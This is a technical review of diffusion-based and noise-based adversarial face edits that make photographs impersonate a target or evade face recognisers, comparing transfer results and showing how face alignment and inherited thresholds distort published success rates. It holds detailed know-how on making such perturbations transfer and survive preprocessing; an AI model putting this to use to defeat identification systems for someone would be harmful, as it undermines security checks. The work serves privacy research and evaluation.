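| DiffProtect | Semantic code | Through a shortened decoding, or one step in the fast version | Inversion, full search, final decoding |
| DiffPrivate, Perturb mode | Latent | Through the denoising run | Tuning of text embeddings, then full search |
| Salar and colleagues | Latent | Through the remaining denoising steps | Tuning of text embeddings, then full search |
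| DiffAIM | Latent at each late step | Through one prediction of the clean latent | Several gradients at each late step |
| Adv-Diffusion | Latent at every step | Only to the predicted clean latent | One guided denoising run |
| ScoreAdv for faces | Noisy image at every step, and the starting noise | Only to the predicted clean image | Several guided denoising runs |
| DiffAM | Network weights | Through the denoising run, during training | Inversion and denoising only |

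Adv-Diffusion appears to need the least computation for a single photograph, since it requires no training and its gradient passes through the recogniser and the decoder but not the denoising network. DiffAM requires the most preparation but the least work afterwards, so it suits someone who wants to process many photographs with the same target and make-up style.

Liu and colleagues report that DiffProtect took 36.4 seconds per photograph of 256 by 256 pixels and the fast version 18.9 seconds, on a server with eight Nvidia A5000 graphics cards. Cutting the passes from $N \times T$ to $N$ saves only about half the time because the slower version already shortens the decoding during its search, and both versions still have to invert the photograph and decode the final result in full. At these speeds, a thousand pictures would take about ten hours with DiffProtect and a little over five with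 the fast version.

Consumer hardware can be enough to make these faces. Sun and colleagues ran all their DiffAM experiments on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming, and Liu, Wang and colleagues used the same type of card for Adv-Diffusion. Most people still don't own a card that powerful, and Le and Carlsson list DiffPrivate's demand for computing power as a limitation. Someone with only a phone would probably have to upload the unprotected photographs to a company's server first.

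## Laboratory tests of transfer to unseen recognisers

To measure transfer, researchers leave one recogniser out of the optimisation and try the finished picture on it.

### The standard experiment

Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) give the fullest account of the usual protocol in *ADV-TGD*. They take 1,000 photographs of different people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and another 1,000 from FFHQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each collection, they choose five target faces and split the photographs into five groups of 200. Every photograph in a group has to impersonate the same target.

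The tests use four recognisers, IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Each is the hidden system once, with the other three as the attacker's surrogates, so each photograph needs four separate attacks. Researchers set each recogniser's threshold at a nominal FAR of 1%. They report success rates for impersonation, not dodging. There are eight rates, one for each recogniser on each of the two photo collections, and papers usually quote their average.

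In the 2026 comparison table, an average of 4.31% of untouched faces pass, although a FAR of 1% should let through only about 1%. MobileFace accepted 136 untouched CelebA-HQ faces (13.6%), when about 10 would be expected. With only five targets, one face that happens to resemble many others could cause much of this excess. Errors in the benchmark's thresholds and in how researchers prepare the faces may also contribute.

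The small number of targets also makes the results less certain than readers might expect from 1,000 photographs. If a method happens to suit one target's face, it will do well on all 200 photographs in that group.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

Liu and colleagues' first test of DiffProtect was smaller, using only IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, which left two surrogates for each attack. DiffProtect succeeded in 60.3% to 78.4% of cases on CelebA-HQ and 52.9% to 57.7% on FFHQ. It averaged about 64% over the six tests, compared with 41% for AMT-GAN, the make-up method, and 36% for TIP-IM, an attack that adds noise.

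Salar and colleagues later tested DiffProtect on all four recognisers, using CelebA-HQ and 332 faces from LADN, a collection assembled for make-up research. Its average success rate was 51.05%, well below the GAN-based CLIP2Protect (64.90%) and about the same as the noise-based TIP-IM (50.06%), although DiffProtect's own paper had reported a large lead over noise. FaceNet explains part of the fall, as DiffProtect's success rate against it was 35.19% on CelebA-HQ. But success also fell from 78.4% to 67.75% on IRSE50 and from 77.9% to 64.33% on MobileFace, even though the attack used three surrogates this time.

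Newer methods did much better on the same two collections. DiffAM reached 77.88%, Salar and colleagues' method 79.17%, and DiffAIM 86.13%. However, Wang and colleagues, who made DiffAIM, also list 81.27% for GIFT, which uses a GAN to alter the whole face. That is higher than two of these three diffusion methods. DiffAIM beats GIFT by about 8 points on CelebA-HQ but by less than 2 on LADN.

Researchers seem to copy many of these figures from one paper to the next. Wang et al. and Salar et al. report rates for six older methods that are identical to a hundredth of a percentage point. Copying saves a lot of computing, but new methods are then compared with results that others produced, possibly with different software or target photographs.

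### The 2026 comparison table

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) compares eleven methods on CelebA-HQ and FFHQ. DiffAttack here refers to the face method that trains a small adapter for each pair of photographs. The table below gives most of the results, with FaceNet shown separately. TI-DIM and P3-Mask add noise, and Adv-CPG uses a diffusion model to make customised portraits.

| Method | Type of change | FaceNet, FFHQ (%) | FaceNet, CelebA-HQ (%) | Average of all eight tests (%) |
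|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | None | 2.10 | 0.80 | 4.31 |
| TI-DIM | Noise | 14.28 | 13.27 | 41.41 |
| TIP-IM | Noise | 58.03 | 37.90 | 50.04 |
| Adv-Diffusion | Diffusion | 29.91 | 33.90 | 57.14 |
| CLIP2Protect | GAN make-up | 43.66 | 41.29 | 61.20 |
| P3-Mask | Noise | 56.18 | 58.43 | 69.58 |
| DiffAM | Diffusion make-up | 63.01 | 61.10 | 74.49 |
| Adv-CPG | Diffusion | 62.84 | 63.50 | 79.65 |
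| DiffAIM | Diffusion | 68.21 | 64.14 | 82.85 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 62.63 | 62.63 | 84.86 |

The four highest averages come from diffusion methods. But using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee a good result, since P3-Mask beats Adv-Diffusion by 12 points on average and in seven of the eight tests. Noise attacks have also improved, so TI-DIM and TIP-IM are weak baselines for a new diffusion method.

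DiffAttack leads DiffAIM by 2 points, which is too little to rank them because results for the same method can differ by much more between papers. DiffAIM's success rate against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ is 64.14% in this table but 79.70% in Wang and colleagues' own paper, which used four targets instead of five. (The average of DiffAIM's eight results is actually 82.98%, and the printed averages for DiffAM and Adv-CPG are also off by about 0.13 points.)

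It is also unclear which of DiffAttack's results are black-box. Ahmadieh and Karimian say in one passage that they rotate the surrogates, so an attack on MobileFace uses FaceNet, IRSE50 and IR152. Elsewhere they describe a fixed set of surrogates, IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, with FaceNet as the unseen system. If the set was fixed, the rates of 87.72% to 95.03% on those three are white-box results. Only the 62.63% on FaceNet is black-box under both descriptions, and DiffAttack trails DiffAIM and Adv-CPG on FaceNet in both collections.

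DiffAttack does about 30 points worse on FaceNet than on the other three recognisers, compared with 22 points for DiffAIM and Adv-CPG and 16 for DiffAM. A wider gap would be expected if the other three had served as surrogates, but it does not prove that they did. FaceNet resists most of the methods, probably because its network and training have less in common with those of the other three, so a method could also show a wide gap in a properly rotated test.

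It is also odd that each of DiffAttack's eight success rates is about 0.988 times the corresponding rate for ADV-TGD, the same researchers' earlier method, which averaged 85.90%. For example, 88.80% becomes 87.72%, and 63.40% becomes 62.63%. Separate experiments would almost never keep the same ratio across four recognisers and two collections. A rate of 87.72% would also mean 877.2 successes among 1,000 photographs. Averaging several runs could produce such a fraction, but it would not explain the constant ratio. The *DiffAttack* paper gives no explanation, and without one the two sets of results should not count as independent evidence.

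### Diffusion against a GAN

Comparisons between finished methods cannot show what the diffusion model contributes, because the methods differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues' experiment with a GAN in place of DiffProtect's diffusion model comes closer. These are the success rates behind the gap of 13 to 28 points:

| Hidden recogniser | CelebA-HQ, GAN (%) | CelebA-HQ, diffusion (%) | FFHQ, GAN (%) | FFHQ, diffusion (%) |
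|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 33.0 | 60.7 | 21.3 | 36.5 |
| IR152 | 16.5 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 33.1 |
| MobileFace | 41.1 | 62.0 | 21.2 | 34.0 |

The average success rate is 26% with the GAN and 44% with the diffusion model. Each number in the latent code could change by up to 0.1 for the GAN and 0.02 for the diffusion model, but the two codes use different scales. A fair comparison would require varying both limits and comparing success rates at settings where people judge the faces to have changed equally.

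The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this diffusion autoencoder worked better than this GAN. Liu and colleagues also judged the autoencoder's pictures to look better. GIFT's results are a reason not to extend the conclusion to GANs in general.

### Why an image transfers

DiffProtect's success against MobileFace, which was not a surrogate, rose from 47.3% after two rounds of search to 60.5% after ten and 63.1% after fifty. Liu and colleagues saw no sign that longer searches overfitted to quirks of the surrogates, which could have made attacks transfer less well if transfer depends on features that recognisers share.

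An experiment with ADV-TGD also fits this explanation. When Ahmadieh and Karimian allowed edits only where the surrogates were most sensitive, 77.5% of the faces fooled IR152, compared with 87.5% when they allowed edits throughout an area defined by facial landmarks. The surrogates' most sensitive spots may be partly specific to those models. The landmark area may also have helped just by letting the search edit more of the face, including the jawline, which the sensitivity map tended to miss.

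Using several surrogates should filter out quirks, and ADV-TGD's identity loss is designed with this in mind:

$$L_{\text{id}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\; \tau_k+\Delta-s_k\bigr)$$

Here $s_k$ is the altered face's similarity to the target on surrogate $k$, $\tau_k$ is that surrogate's threshold and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. Once the similarity exceeds the threshold by the margin, the surrogate adds nothing to the loss, so the search concentrates on the remaining surrogates. The margin matters for transfer because a face that barely passes on the surrogates could easily fail on a recogniser with a slightly different decision boundary.

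It is hard to say how much each extra surrogate helps. DiffProtect did better against IRSE50 with two surrogates in its own paper than with three in Salar and colleagues' test, but the tests differed in other ways.

Researchers can also vary the input to the surrogates, and *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to do it. Some attacks apply a random transformation to the whole picture in every round, while others cut it into blocks and shuffle or rotate them. Another, DFANet, randomly switches off parts of the surrogate's internal features, which has much the same effect as attacking many slightly different recognisers. In each case, a change that works only under one exact arrangement of pixels or features stops helping, so the search has to find a more robust one.

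The noise attacks that Salar and colleagues list provide decent evidence for this. MI-FGSM, which smooths the search by adding momentum, had an average success rate of 30.63%. TI-DIM, which also varies the inputs and makes the attack less sensitive to small shifts of the picture, averaged 41.64%. Against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ, success rose from 2.58% with MI-FGSM to 15.30% with TI-DIM.

Chen and colleagues argue that broad, meaningful changes transfer better than fine noise. Ahmadieh and Karimian split ADV-TGD's changes into coarse and fine patterns and found most of the energy in the coarse and middle range, where one would expect changes to the jaw or the depth of the face. But P3-Mask shows that noise can also transfer fairly well, so meaningful changes are at most one of several ways to achieve transfer.

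### A GAN that transfers better

If transfer depends on making meaningful changes, attacks from a GAN that makes them should transfer as well as those from a diffusion model. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *STYLEAT*. They built an attack called BoundStyle to help train a defence, and compared it with a version of DiffPrivate that changes the diffusion latent within a fixed limit.

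BoundStyle uses StyleGAN3, a GAN that generates faces from a latent code. It finds a code that reproduces a photograph, then fine-tunes the generator to make the match nearly exact. It then searches for a small change to the code that makes the altered face less similar to another photograph of the same person. This is a dodging attack, whereas the standard benchmark measures impersonation.

Shapira and colleagues made images against each of seven recognisers in turn, using a single surrogate each time, and tested them on the other six. They summarise the outcome in a transfer score. Write $\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}$ for the success rate on recogniser $j$ of images made against recogniser $i$. With $N$ recognisers, the score is

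$$T_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i$$

Suppose there are only two recognisers, A and B. Images made against A fool A 60% of the time and B 45% of the time, so $T_A = 45/60 = 0.75$. Images made against B fool B 50% of the time and A 20% of the time, so $T_B = 20/50 = 0.40$. The transfer score is the average, 0.575. A score of 1 would mean that, on average, an attack works as well on a recogniser it was not made for as on the one it was made for.

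On 216 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), BoundStyle scored 0.76 and DiffPrivate 0.43. On 156 pairs from VGG-Face, the scores were 0.86 and 0.68. DiffPrivate's images transferred especially poorly between types of network. On LFW, SwinT, a vision transformer, correctly matched 49% of the faces when the researchers attacked it directly, and 90% to 97% when they made the images against convolutional networks.

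BoundStyle makes coarser changes to pictures, mainly in ageing, lighting, head pose and the width of the face. DiffPrivate's changes contain more fine detail, and filters such as JPEG compression weaken it far more. Shapira and colleagues, who analysed both attacks, conclude that DiffPrivate owes part of its success to imperceptible noise. A natural-looking picture made with a diffusion model can evidently still rely on the kind of pixel pattern that the model was supposed to replace.

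The transfer score is black-box success divided by white-box success, so a weak attack can score higher than a strong one. DiffPrivate was the stronger attack in the white-box tests, with an average success rate of about 84% on VGG-Face against 63% for BoundStyle. Multiplying these rates by the transfer scores gives rough black-box success rates of 57% for DiffPrivate and 54% for BoundStyle, so the two fooled unseen recognisers about equally often on VGG-Face. On LFW, the same estimate gives 28% for DiffPrivate and 41% for BoundStyle, so BoundStyle, the GAN, has a real advantage there.

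DiffPrivate's stopping rule may explain some of that advantage. It normally stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate, so the face ends up only just past the threshold. Shapira and colleagues switched the rule off on LFW and got transfer scores of 0.53 to 0.61, with the highest after the longest search. Shorter searches did not transfer better, which they take as evidence that the gap comes from the attacks themselves. They caution that these scores are not directly comparable with the main results. Even so, 0.61 is more than halfway from 0.43 to BoundStyle's 0.76, which suggests that stopping early substantially reduces DiffPrivate's transfer.

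The other problem is that the faces had changed a lot. Shapira and colleagues measured transfer at the strongest settings, where people correctly matched only 33% of BoundStyle's faces and 47% of DiffPrivate's to the original person, compared with about 85% for unaltered photographs. An edit that makes someone look like a different person will transfer very well, because every recogniser should reject the match. BoundStyle's faces had changed more, which may explain some of its better transfer.

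Even with these reservations, the results make it hard to credit diffusion itself for good transfer. They don't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which the GAN did worse. BoundStyle fine-tunes its generator for every photograph and only has to stop a face from matching its owner, while Liu and colleagues' GAN had to make a face match a particular target. The kind of change and how far the search pushes it probably matter more than the type of generator.

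### Why impersonation does not imply dodging

An image classifier picks one label for each picture, but a face recogniser can match the same face to two people. Zhou and colleagues call such a face a multi-identity sample and found examples even among unaltered photographs.

An altered face's embedding often has to move much further to stop matching the sitter (dodging) than to match the target (impersonation). Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.241 for IRSE50, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. If the sitter's and target's embeddings are 90 degrees apart, moving the sitter's embedding 14 degrees towards the target is enough for impersonation, but dodging requires moving it more than 76 degrees.

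On a surrogate, the attacker can keep altering the face until it crosses both boundaries, so that it matches the target and no longer matches its owner. Zhou and colleagues point out that a hidden recogniser has its boundaries in different places, so the face may cross only one of them. Suppose the two identities are 90 degrees apart, and the search moves the embedding 80 degrees towards the target on the surrogate but only 40 degrees on the hidden recogniser. On the hidden recogniser, the face is then 50 degrees from the target, with a similarity of 0.64, and 40 degrees from its owner, with a similarity of 0.77. Both similarities are high enough for a match, so the impersonation transfers but the dodge fails. Zhou and colleagues tested images from earlier impersonation attacks and found that most of those that succeeded in the black-box setting failed to dodge.

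Kwon and Zhang found the same problem in privacy methods. They tested TIP-IM, AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and DiffAM on 100 CelebA-HQ faces, and methods with good impersonation rates often did much worse at dodging. They add that impersonation may not help someone who wants privacy. If the searcher has a photograph of the sitter but none of the target, matching the target does not protect the sitter.

Zhou and colleagues tried to optimise for dodging and impersonation at once by adding the two losses together, but changes that help the dodging can spoil the impersonation. Their method, Adv-Pruning, starts with an image made this way and removes the smallest parts of the noise, which contribute least. It then adds new noise in the same places, this time weighted towards dodging. They report that this improves dodging without losing the impersonation. The method relies on removing noise from individual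 pixels, so it would be hard to apply to a diffusion edit that changes the face as a whole.

The diffusion-based dodging method from Salar and colleagues also pursues both goals. In a test on 500 people, which used a different photograph of each person for comparison, protection succeeded in 85.0% to 90.2% of cases, depending on the recogniser. This is better evidence for privacy than an impersonation rate, because it measures whether a person's own photographs still match.

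DiffAIM's results varied widely with the test used. Its average impersonation rate on CelebA-HQ was 90%. Wang and colleagues also searched for 500 of its altered faces in a gallery that held a photograph of each sitter and of the four targets. The intended target came first in only 35.0% of searches and in the top five in 84.2%. They did not record where the sitters ranked, but the sitter's own photograph probably came first in many of the searches where the target did not.

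## What happens to the results when the test itself is corrected

Every success rate in the previous section depends on how the researcher prepares the picture for the recogniser and which threshold they use, both of which they choose after finishing the attack. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, from November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues found problems with both choices. When they corrected them, some success rates fell by more than half, while one method that had looked weak did much better.

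### How published tests prepare the photograph

A working system aligns each face before computing its embedding. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked whether researchers do the same by reading the code of thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026. Three had no public evaluation script, so for those they relied on the attack code or the paper.

Only TIP-IM, the noise attack from 2021, aligns faces in its own test. Seven methods, including DiffAM, Adv-Diffusion, DiffProtect, DiffPrivate and GIFT, shrink the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size, though one of the seven, Adv-Makeup, starts from photographs that are already aligned. Four others, including CLIP2Protect, crop the photograph to the face detector's box but do not rotate or scale the face to fit a template. The remaining paper, *Adv-CPG* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), does not document this step.

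Even a single method can mix cropped and uncropped images. The code from Salar and colleagues crops the photograph to a box when it measures impersonation but uses the whole photograph when it measures dodging, so the two rates are hard to compare. CLIP2Protect's code scores a cropped face but saves the uncropped picture, so anyone who later tests the saved file is testing a different image from the one that was scored.

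The thresholds vary much less. Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four numbers: 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace. The earliest copy that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is in Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021. AMT-GAN adopted them nine months later, and methods unrelated to make-up have since used them too. None of the papers explains how the values were set. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still used all four in June 2026.

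### What alignment does to dodging

To measure the effect of the input, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered photographs twice, once whole and once after alignment. They measured dodging against the unaltered original and set new thresholds for each kind of input at a FAR of 1%. The main runs used 1,000 FFHQ faces, with each of the four standard recognisers as the hidden system in turn.

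All the attacks in this test add noise. MI-FGSM is a standard attack that spreads noise over the whole picture. SSM-Attack, the team's earlier method, uses a network that sets how much noise each pixel may receive, and puts most of it on the face. The team also tested a version of SSM-Attack with the same noise limit for every pixel.

| Attack | Dodging success, whole photograph (%) | Dodging success, aligned face (%) | Change in points |
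|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8 | 24.4 | -30.5 |
| SSM-Attack, even limit | 89.7 | 72.5 | -17.2 |
| SSM-Attack | 92.9 | 86.0 | -6.9 |
| TIP-IM | 17.8 | 42.9 | +25.2 |

MI-FGSM therefore lost 56% of its measured protection, and SSM-Attack lost 7%. The 56% is probably too high, because the FaceNet surrogate received wrongly normalised colour values in the main run. When the team corrected this and regenerated the images, MI-FGSM lost 36%.

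The 7% is not very reassuring either, because it applies only to four recognisers from 2016 to 2019. On three newer recognisers that no attack had used as a surrogate, SSM-Attack lost between 20% and 69% of its protection, and MI-FGSM lost at least 90%. On average, MI-FGSM fooled the newer recognisers 40.9% of the time when they were given whole photographs and 1.9% of the time when they were given aligned faces.

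Matching an altered photograph against its own original is artificial because a search engine would normally hold other photographs of the person. The team repeated the test on 142 people from CelebA-HQ, using up to nine other photographs of each, and MI-FGSM still lost 27.5 points. They also replaced their own alignment code with InsightFace, a public library that handles everything from detection to embedding. On the three newer recognisers, a version of MI-FGSM lost 38 to 55 points of dodging success, about the same drop as with their own code.

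Cropping photographs to a detector's box often reduced the attack's success as much as aligning the faces did, and sometimes more. The researchers had expected the results to fall between those for whole photographs and aligned faces. On one of the newer recognisers, the attack succeeded 74.7% of the time with whole photographs, 20.0% with aligned faces and 10.0% with boxes. A box removes the background but leaves the face at a size that depends on the detector, so it isn't a halfway step towards alignment.

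On whole photographs, TIP-IM came last of four attacks by 42 points, but on aligned faces it was within the range of the other three. It did better after alignment because it optimises its noise on an aligned face and then pastes the result back into the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues had predicted this improvement before running the test. Many diffusion papers use TIP-IM as their noise-attack baseline, so some of their comparisons may have been unfair to it. It is hard to say how much this matters, because those papers mostly report impersonation and this result is for dodging.

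### Why resampling weakens the noise

Alignment changes several things at once. The team separated them by adding one step at a time, and setting a new threshold after each:

| Step | MI-FGSM, change in points | SSM-Attack, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove noise outside the crop | -4.7 | -0.4 |
| Resample the face at the aligned size | -26.6 | -9.5 |
| Rotate the face | -1.5 | -0.4 |
| Find landmarks on the altered photograph | +1.8 | +3.8 |
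| Total | -30.9 | -6.6 |

The totals include rounding, and another order of steps could give somewhat different numbers. Cropping removes about 39% of the picture but causes little of the loss, most of which comes from resampling. Shrinking a whole photograph from 256 by 256 pixels to 112 by 112 reduces everything by a factor of about 2.3. The aligned crop is a square about 199 pixels wide, so it is reduced by a factor of only about 1.8, and the face reaches the recogniser 1.28 times larger than the attack was designed for.

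MI-FGSM's success depends on where the program samples the image. The program reduces a row of 256 pixels to 112 values by sampling it at 112 positions. An attack that optimises through this step can produce very fine noise that has the right values at exactly those positions, so moving them slightly changes the sampled values and disrupts the pattern. Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the sampling grid by half an output pixel, without changing the scale or the crop, and MI-FGSM's success against IR152 fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. When they forced MI-FGSM to use a much coarser pattern, the average loss from the same shift dropped from 30.0 points to 1.2.

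SSM-Attack already uses coarser noise and lost at most 3.5 points to the shift, but it works less well when the face is larger than expected. After alignment, it fooled IR152 95.3% of the time with the face at the expected size, 71.0% at 1.28 times that size, and 52.3% at 1.47 times.

Coarse noise does not fully prevent the loss. TI-FGSM, another noise attack, has 91% of its energy in coarse patterns and is barely affected by the half-pixel shift, but it still lost 17.9 points after alignment. The location of the noise also matters. In a separate experiment, concentrating fine noise on the face reduced the loss from 21.7 points to 6.9, although it also doubled the maximum change allowed to any pixel.

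Some of the apparent transfer between networks comes from a shared way of shrinking the picture. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace all take pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, so when one of them is the hidden system, it samples a whole photograph at the same positions as two of the surrogates. FaceNet takes 160 by 160. When Parlayıcı and colleagues forced FaceNet onto the 112 by 112 grid, MI-FGSM's loss after alignment rose from 9.5 points to 28.5. The difference in grids may be one reason noise attacks do so badly against FaceNet in published tables.

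Noise can survive alignment if the attack accounts for it from the start. Including alignment in the optimisation raised MI-FGSM's success on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%, and SSM-Attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. LowKey had already done this in 2021, but later methods dropped it. The fix worked less well on the newer recognisers, where SSM-Attack still lost up to 13.5 points.

### When the face detector changes

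The year before, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier stage of the same process in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They gave the attacker full access to the recogniser, ArcFace, and varied only the image preparation, using seven face detectors and four ways of interpolating between pixels when shrinking a picture. They tested three noise attacks (LowKey, TIP-IM and MIM, another name for MI-FGSM) on 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people.

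When the attacker and the system used the same detector, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. With different detectors, the lowest success rate was 22%, for LowKey images. The size of the drop depended on the pair of detectors. MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace draw similar boxes around faces, and images made with any of them nearly always worked with the other two.

The interpolation method made little difference, except that one attack failed almost completely when the researchers built it with the crudest method. This fits the later finding that, in resampling, the position and scale of the samples matter much more than the exact formula for blending neighbouring pixels.

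Croft and colleagues did not align the faces in their tests, which probably explains why the choice of detector mattered so much. Two detectors can produce quite different boxes but still place the eyes and mouth in nearly the same positions. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared MTCNN with RetinaFace after alignment, and SSM-Attack's success rate was 86.0% with one detector and 84.5% with the other.

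The two teams seem to disagree about what happens when noise confuses the detector. Croft and colleagues found that noise weakened the attacks by slightly shifting the detected box. For LowKey, the average similarity between the altered face and the original rose from -0.58 to -0.30. In the later experiments, shifted landmarks helped the attack by 2 to 4 points. The results probably differ because Croft's team optimised the noise for one exact box, so any shift made it less effective. The later team made its noise for whole photographs, so it did not depend on an exact box, and a badly aligned face is harder to recognise.

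To make the attacks more robust, Croft and colleagues randomly varied the detector and the scale during optimisation. With OpenCV as the system's detector, this raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90%. The later experiments suggest that such variation provides only part of the benefit of optimising through alignment itself. For SSM-Attack, random scaling gained about 6 points, compared with 12 for optimising through alignment.

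### A measure that needs no threshold

A fall in the success rate is an unreliable measure of how much alignment weakens an attack. If the attack almost never works, its success rate can't fall far. If it is very strong, most faces score so far below the threshold that their scores can rise a good deal before any of them match again. When Parlayıcı and colleagues varied the strength of MI-FGSM, alignment lowered its success rate by 2.7 points at the weakest setting, 22.2 in the middle and 5.2 at the strongest.

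They therefore looked at the scores themselves. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between an altered photograph and its original, with both prepared in the same way. Dodging succeeds when the margin $m = \tau - c$ is positive. Going from whole photographs to aligned faces changes the margin by

$$m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{whole}} = (\tau_{\text{aligned}} - \tau_{\text{whole}}) - (c_{\text{aligned}} - c_{\text{whole}})$$

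An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself under both inputs, so its margin changes by $\tau_{\text{aligned}} - \tau_{\text{whole}}$. That part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves

$$\Delta\cos = c_{\text{whole}} - c_{\text{aligned}}$$

Suppose an altered photograph has a cosine similarity to its original of 0.15 when the whole photographs are compared and 0.26 after alignment. Then $\Delta\cos$ is -0.11, which means that alignment has made the face more similar to the original. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold. As the strength of MI-FGSM varied, the largest average shift in similarity was only 1.34 times the smallest, whereas the largest fall in attack success was 8.2 times the smallest.

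By this measure, MI-FGSM's average shift was -0.109 on the four standard recognisers and -0.239 on the three newer ones. For SSM-Attack, the averages were -0.013 and -0.142, which the team describes as a defect 10.7 times larger on newer recognisers. That ratio is misleading because SSM-Attack's score on MobileFace moved the other way, by +0.136, and cancelled out most of the shift on the other three standard recognisers. Without MobileFace, the standard recognisers' average is -0.063 and the ratio falls to about 2.3.

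Parlayıcı and colleagues report the MobileFace exception, which appears in five of six combinations of attack and photo collection. They trace about half of it to MobileFace giving unusually high scores to whole photographs of different people, but do not explain the rest.

The measure also cannot show whether a photograph is protected. A shift of 0.11 makes no difference to a face far below the threshold but can expose one just under it.

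### Thresholds that do not fit the input

A threshold belongs to a particular kind of input as well as to a recogniser. To check the inherited ones, Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 unaltered FFHQ photographs, compared all 124,750 pairs, and found the score that 1% of the pairs reached:

| Recogniser | Inherited threshold | Correct for aligned faces | Correct for whole photographs | Actual FAR, aligned (%) | Actual FAR, whole (%) |
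|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41 | 2.32 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82 | 3.67 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79 | 5.36 |

The last two columns give the FAR that the inherited thresholds produce. These thresholds are roughly right for aligned faces, but on whole photographs they accept 2.3% to 5.4% of strangers instead of 1%, because two such photographs often have similar backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity score.

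For MobileFace, the inherited threshold is 0.302 and the correct one is 0.402. Suppose an altered whole photograph scores 0.35 against the target. A researcher using the inherited threshold would count a successful impersonation, but under the correct threshold the attack has failed. The error runs the other way for dodging. If the altered photograph scores 0.35 against its owner, the researcher would count a match and therefore a failed dodge, even though the dodge succeeds under the correct threshold.

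On whole photographs, the inherited thresholds therefore make impersonation look more successful than it is, and dodging less successful. They also make the damage from alignment look much smaller. With the inherited thresholds, MI-FGSM would have lost 19.3 points in the main dodging test instead of 30.5.

FFHQ doesn't identify the people in its photographs, so a few of the pairs might show the same person. The team repeated the check with 500 different people from CelebA-HQ. At the inherited thresholds, the recognisers accepted 1.5% to 8.9% of strangers on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned faces. The difference was clear for three recognisers but not for FaceNet, where the margins of error overlapped.

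The 8.9% was for MobileFace, and it helps explain why that recogniser accepts so many untouched faces in published tables. It accepts 12.68% of them in the DiffAM paper by Sun and colleagues and 23.1% in the Flux-Guard paper by Wang and colleagues, although both papers nominally use a FAR of 1%. The threshold explains only part of these high rates, and the small number of target faces may explain much of the rest.

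### Re-running DiffAM

Parlayıcı and colleagues re-ran only one diffusion method, DiffAM, along with AMT-GAN, the older make-up method. Both do impersonation. This table gives their average success rates for each combination of input and threshold. The two DiffAM rates for aligned faces are calculated from the differences the team reports.

| Method | Whole, inherited threshold (%) | Whole, correct threshold (%) | Aligned, inherited threshold (%) | Aligned, correct threshold (%) |
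|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | 30.2 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| DiffAM | 31.6 | 14.7 | 25.9 | 22.8 |

Correcting the threshold on whole photographs cuts both rates by more than half. But the best estimate of DiffAM's rate against a system that aligns faces is about 23%, not 14.7%. Almost all of the difference comes from MobileFace, the recogniser whose two correct thresholds are furthest apart.

With correct thresholds, alignment did not clearly weaken either method. AMT-GAN's fall of 1.3 points is within the margin of error, and DiffAM gained. Shifting the sampling grid by half a pixel lowered their rates by only 2.0 and 1.2 points. Such small drops would be expected if make-up changes broad areas of colour rather than fine patterns. The input problem has therefore been shown for dodging with noise, while the evidence against published impersonation rates comes from the thresholds.

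Nobody has run the same detailed tests on dodging with diffusion. Salar and colleagues reported dodging rates of 85% to 90%, which their code measures on whole photographs with the inherited thresholds. Correcting those low thresholds would raise the rates, but aligning the faces could lower them by an unknown amount. Broad changes to a face will probably survive alignment better than MI-FGSM's noise did. DiffPrivate may be more vulnerable to alignment, because Shapira and colleagues found that it relies partly on fine noise.

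DiffAM's 31.6% is also far below the 75.79% that Sun and colleagues published for CelebA-HQ, even though both figures use whole photographs and the inherited thresholds. DiffAM's own evaluation code gave 30.8% for the same pictures, so the scoring doesn't explain the gap. The public code must have produced less effective pictures than the ones behind the published result. Parlayıcı and colleagues kept its settings and changed it only as needed to run on current software and a smaller graphics card, and all the training runs finished.

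They found two differences from the published experiment. Sun and colleagues averaged their results over five make-up styles, while the public code uses one by default. They also divided 1,000 photographs among four targets, whereas the new test used the same 100 for every target. For one target, running all five styles raised the average from 33.8% to 40.0%, which closes 15% of the gap and leaves 35.8 points unexplained.

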